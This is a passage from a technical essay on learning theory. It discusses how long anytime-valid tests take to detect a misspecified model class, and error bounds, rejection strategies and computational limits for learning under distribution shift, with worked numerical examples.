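ln(1/α)/KL

observations, where KL is the smallest KL divergence from the truth to a member of the class. For convex classes, Shekhar proves that the universal-predictor test matches this limit as α approaches zero. For the fair coin with two models that give heads a probability of 0.4 or 0.6, a test with α = 0.01 needs at least 226 tosses on average. The Bayesian agent never notices that both models are wrong, so an alarm after even a few thousand tosses would be valuable.

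Small errors take much longer to detect. If the only model gives heads a probability of 49.95%, the limit is 9.2 million tosses. Halving the error quadruples the limit.

This delay matters because the pessimistic agent's safety bound grows with C, the factor by which the true environment can make a history more probable than the agent's best model does. Shekhar's limit implies that, when the alarm sounds, the logarithm of this ratio for the actual history is on average at least ln(1/α). With α = 0.01, the evidence that triggers the alarm typically corresponds to a bound at least a hundred times weaker, for example 0.1 instead of 0.001. A designer who wants a useful warning has to start with a bound low enough to remain acceptable after that increase.

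One can also test a class by calculating the evidence against each member and using the smallest amount. *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (2026) suggests this for future research, but notes that such tests can be less sensitive than ones designed to accumulate evidence as fast as possible. For bandits, *Universal and data-adaptive algorithms for model selection in linear contextual bandits* (2021) describes tests that choose between model classes, though the efficient ones rely on assumptions about the inputs.

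An alarm is strong evidence that the class is wrong, but it doesn't show how much the error matters. With enough data, the test rejects a class even if its error is a harmless one in a million. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that the class is right, since the error may be too small to detect yet or may affect only inputs that have not arrived. The theorem assumes that future observations come from the same distribution as past ones, so it gives no assurance about a new situation.

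### When the new inputs look different

Sometimes a learner can examine new inputs before it has any labels for them. A hospital might have X-rays and diagnoses for its own patients but only X-rays from another hospital. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner use the unlabelled inputs to decide whether to trust its classifier on them. The learner must satisfy two conditions with high probability.

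- If it accepts, its classifier's error rate on the new distribution is at most ε.
- If the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

The second condition stops the learner from rejecting everything. One method checks whether the averages of the features, and of products of a few features, are nearly the same in both sets. Another finds the region where classifiers that fit the training data disagree, and accepts only if few new inputs fall there. This resembles KWIK, where the learner asks when the surviving hypotheses disagree, but it judges a whole set of inputs at once.

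Both conditions above assume that one hypothesis labels the training and new inputs correctly. Without realizability, the guarantee depends on

λ = min over f in H of (f's training error + f's error on the new distribution).

Klivans and colleagues obtain an error of order λ + ε for several classes, and prove that no learner can remove the dependence on λ. The bar owner's problem shows why. Suppose the same guest lists keep arriving with the same frequencies, but the peacemaker has stopped calming people down. If the instigator and the peacemaker are both present on 10% of evenings, the old rule is now wrong on 10% of evenings. The inputs haven't changed, so the learner has to accept. Stavropoulos (2026) points out in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that λ can't generally be estimated without labels from the new distribution, so this learner doesn't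 know λ, just as a KWIK learner doesn't know D.

Stavropoulos does reduce the multiplier. A standard guarantee is λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in the class. The new method looks for a classifier h that satisfies a stronger condition: for every f in the class, h and f disagree on at most a fraction ε more of the new inputs than f's training error. Let f* be the hypothesis that achieves λ. On the new distribution, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with f* or where f* is wrong, so its error is at most

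f*'s training error + ε + f*'s error on the new distribution = λ + ε.

With opt = 5% and λ = 10%, the limit falls from 15% to 10%, plus ε. The learner can check the stronger condition without new labels, but it still can't tell whether λ is 10% or 50%.

Rejecting individual inputs is more useful when only some of them are strange. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, repeatedly look for regions that contain many more new inputs than the training data would predict, and reject the inputs there. Let λ_train and λ_new be the two parts of λ. If the learner may reject at most a fraction η of training inputs, the chance that it accepts a new input and misclassifies it is at most

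λ_new + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε.

With λ_new = 1% and λ_train = opt = 0.1%, the limit is 5% + ε for η = 5% and 21% + ε for η = 1%. This steep rise as η falls is at least partly unavoidable. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite examples by Goldwasser and colleagues in which either the error or the rejection rate must be at least of order √λ_train. If the best hypothesis is wrong on one training input in 10,000, this lower bound is about 1%, ignoring constants, which is a hundred times the training error.

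Certification can also take far more computation than learning. For convex sets in d dimensions with Gaussian training inputs, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan report that ordinary learning takes roughly 2^√d time for a fixed accuracy, while any learner that must also certify its classifier needs time exponential in d. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the training distribution can be anything, rejecting whole sets is computationally equivalent to rejecting single inputs, and both are hard even for linear classifiers. However, if some linear classifier is exactly right, a learner that can request labels for points of its choice before it sees the new inputs can efficiently learn linear classifiers and decide which inputs to reject.

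Even with λ = 0, these guarantees limit only the average error over a distribution from which the learner has samples. If ε = 1% and one new input in a million is fatal to misclassify, a learner can satisfy every condition and still misclassify that input. An agent that receives its inputs one at a time from an adversary has no sample to test. The mentor-query agent's distance check applies to each new input separately, but it needs exact distances, which the agent can't confirm from the inputs alone.
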